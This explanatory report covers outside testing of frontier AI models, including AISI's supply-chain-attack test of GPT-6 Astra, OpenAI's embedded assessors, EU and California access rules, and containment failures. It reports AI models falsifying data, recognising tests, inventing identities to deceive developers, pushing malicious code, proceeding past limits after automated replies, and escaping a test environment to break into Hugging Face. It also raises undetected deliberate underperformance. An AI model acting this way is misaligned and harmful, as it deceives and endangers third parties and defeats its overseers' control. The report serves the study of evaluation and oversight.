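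METR's list of what OpenAI provided did not include fine-tuning, without which testers can miss weaknesses in safeguards. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A tester who could only query the models would have seen that the filtering worked but missed this weakness.

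Being able to read a model's reasoning can change how much weight testers give a good result. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was in a test in 50.6% of samples. Given this test awareness and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

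Outside testers with access to internal records can have more material than they can review themselves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers.

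Access usually comes with conditions on publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

Testers may also want to keep their questions from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most in cybersecurity and in tests by government bodies. For a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute, so computing time needn't be an obstacle.

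### The UK institute's test of Astra

Before OpenAI released Astra, AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, for example through malicious code in a public project. Models had recently attempted such attacks against real open-source projects during testing.

AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models produced the response to every action, so Astra could not reach a real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the test, reports that Astra ran at maximum reasoning effort, with its cyber safeguards off and its reasoning visible. Some runs began partway through a task, with a summary of earlier work like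 the ones agents write when they run out of space for text, so that AISI could observe the late stages of a long task without running all of it.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

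OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's results, gives a figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs), lower than AISI's 29.2%. The two percentages most likely come from different sets of runs. AISI treated some scenarios separately after early testing and used the remaining 90 to measure Astra's behaviour across the full range. It also ran scenarios with handwritten openings and no summaries of earlier work. A stricter definition of an attack wouldn't explain the difference, because the 29.2% counts only completed attacks, and a stricter count should produce a lower figure. Both percentages describe how Astra behaves in scenarios designed to tempt it, so neither estimates how often it would attack anyone in ordinary use.

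The test measures behaviour as well as ability. For any model,

share of runs with a completed attack = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% could mean that it tried in 63% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, which would suggest a model that was willing but not very capable. It could also mean that it tried in 7% of runs and succeeded in nine-tenths of those, which would suggest a capable but restrained model. Success also depended on fooling language models that played the developers, and they may be easier to deceive than people.

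According to OpenAI's card, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 after AISI rewrote the task to rule out the internet more explicitly. Astra's ability was the same in both versions, so the drop must come from a change in its behaviour. A rate of 0.4% is still high for a model that runs often. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack in 250 runs would be about 63%.

In a subset of runs likely to produce attacks, Astra's reasoning considered the limits of its task every time. It often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply (27%), even in some cases where it had recognised the reply as automated. The two older models never asked. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems.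 But other developers' models had taken harmful actions after wrongly calling real surroundings simulated, so a model that attacks only when it believes its surroundings are simulated could still attack real ones.

AISI could not have learned most of this from the public product. AISI thinks OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. A tester with only customer access would then have seen blocked requests and little sign of what Astra was trying to do.

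### From an audit to an option

OpenAI's 2023 framework required outside checks. It stated that the tests behind the scorecard "will be audited" by qualified independent parties, who would either reproduce the results or review the methods. The 2025 framework provides for outside evaluation of capabilities "when available and feasible", and only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing. It treats outside tests of safeguards separately, and OpenAI also decides whether those are warranted.

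The newer wording reflects how few organisations can do this work, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether anyone will check the company's claims. The 2023 text required audits and let OpenAI decide only how often they happened.

OpenAI did more for Astra than the 2025 framework requires. Besides AISI and Apollo, it gave access to Irregular, a security company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's paper, describes three sets of tests, one of which used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and credits OpenAI for the depth of evaluation Irregular was able to do. However, the framework does not require OpenAI to provide this additional access for its next model.

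Companies again promised more access in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase, "employee-like access".

### The embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. That would be very deep access, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed to provide for that assessor's task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms.

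| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
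| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four is assigned to check a dangerous-capability score. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR may run elicitation experiments, but to bring out misbehaviour rather than to measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon. Transluce reviews alignment tests. A longer assessment, planned for early 2027, would also give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions, which is the closest the programme comes to the capability thresholds. For now, these assessments do not test OpenAI's claims that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement.

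Apollo's work could still affect how much anyone trusts those claims. One of the four propositions it will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. If Apollo finds that it could not, a low score would be weaker evidence of low ability, because the model might have underperformed on purpose without anyone noticing.

Most critics objected to the gap between the programme and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI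 safety researcher, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to bargain for small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally. One useful protection in Apollo's terms is that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that.

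The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but how much that matters depends on the claim being checked. A tester checking a capability score needs a helpful-only model, computing power and transcripts of the developer's tests far more than access to the developer's Slack. But internal messages and unsupervised conversations could be the best evidence of whether the developer left an awkward result out of its report. The limits do the most harm on questions such as whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz notes none of the four assessments addresses.

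Outside work at Anthropic has come closer to testing a capability threshold. NPR cites a METR report from 5 November on how much AI was speeding up the company's model development, a question relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Querying a model could not have produced that estimate, because it concerns how the company's own staff work. The estimate is not a check on the finding that Claude Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2.

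### What the rules require

The European Union has the most specific rules on access. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's rules on monitoring after release require signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and, where available, to its reasoning. Signatories must also give them access to the corresponding version with the "fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Evaluators need this version to measure a pre-mitigation score. The company may provide access through an interface or on its own premises, and may apply stricter security and admit fewer evaluators for the version with the fewest mitigations.

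The code separately requires signatories to have independent evaluators help assess a model's systemic risks. A signatory is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it makes reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and fails, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption resembles OpenAI's "when available and feasible", but it requires the company to search first.

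A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the Act. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can do this when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The power applies to investigations of particular models, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a given capability score.

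California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they use outside testers but does not require them to give testers access. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could report that none were involved and still comply. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that falsely claimed outside confirmation would break the law.

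OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, says the signatories agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A review of safeguards would fit that description even if nobody outside the company tested the model without them. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's embedded assessments may plausibly meet the Accord, though not Altman's earlier pledge.

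### The danger of testing without safeguards

Any rule that gives outside testers a model without safeguards has to account for the damage the model can do during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the maximum cyber abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced the models' refusals and left its production classifiers off (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models could install software packages through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, broke into it, and took the solutions from its production database.

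OpenAI found that the models had been trying to solve the test and saw no sign of a wider purpose. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

AISI had an incident of its own the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. By those counts, Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, although OpenAI says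 the setup didn't work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

To match what a human attacker would have, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and thought attacks on real targets were an entirely unsurprising result.

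The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own test, so excluding outside testers would not have prevented it. Developers have to run models without safeguards to apply their own frameworks, so the danger exists whether or not anyone else takes part. But each additional tester adds another environment to secure. Anthropic's models also got into the systems of three organisations that summer, after a misconfiguration left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

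Suppose each organisation that runs such tests has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. With one developer and five outside testers, the chance of at least one breach is about 11%. If all six used a shared facility that cut the risk to 0.5% each, that chance would fall to about 3%, compared with the original 2% for the developer alone. These figures are invented and assume that breaches are independent, but they suggest that the quality of the facilities can matter more than the number of testers.

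Isolation is the most obvious remedy, and it need not prevent a strong result. AISI later ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off, and both Astra models still took over the network. However, an offline score may understate what an attacker with internet access could achieve. Isolation is also hard to get right. OpenAI had described its environment as highly isolated, but the models got out through the one service it had left connected. AISI says containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

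Alternatively, the developer could run the tests while outsiders supply the tasks and watch. This keeps the unsafeguarded model with the developer. The outsiders would have to confirm which version was running and with what settings, and they would need a way to hide their questions if they didn't want the developer to learn them. This arrangement would be reasonable for biology, where much of the testing consists of questions and answers. In cybersecurity, it protects the weights but does little to stop the model from escaping, since the model still needs tools and a network to attack.

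Monitoring limits the damage when isolation fails. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started three days earlier. General security software raised the alarm after it detected unusual data transfers. AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring of evaluations that can block actions outside an evaluation's scope.

After its own incident, AISI used a safer method to test Astra's behaviour, in which language models simulate every tool and website. A model can then attempt a supply-chain attack without harming anyone. However, the model may notice that its environment is simulated, as Astra often suspected. Simulation also can't replace real software in a test of hacking ability, because a language model simulating a server can accept an exploit that would fail on a real one.
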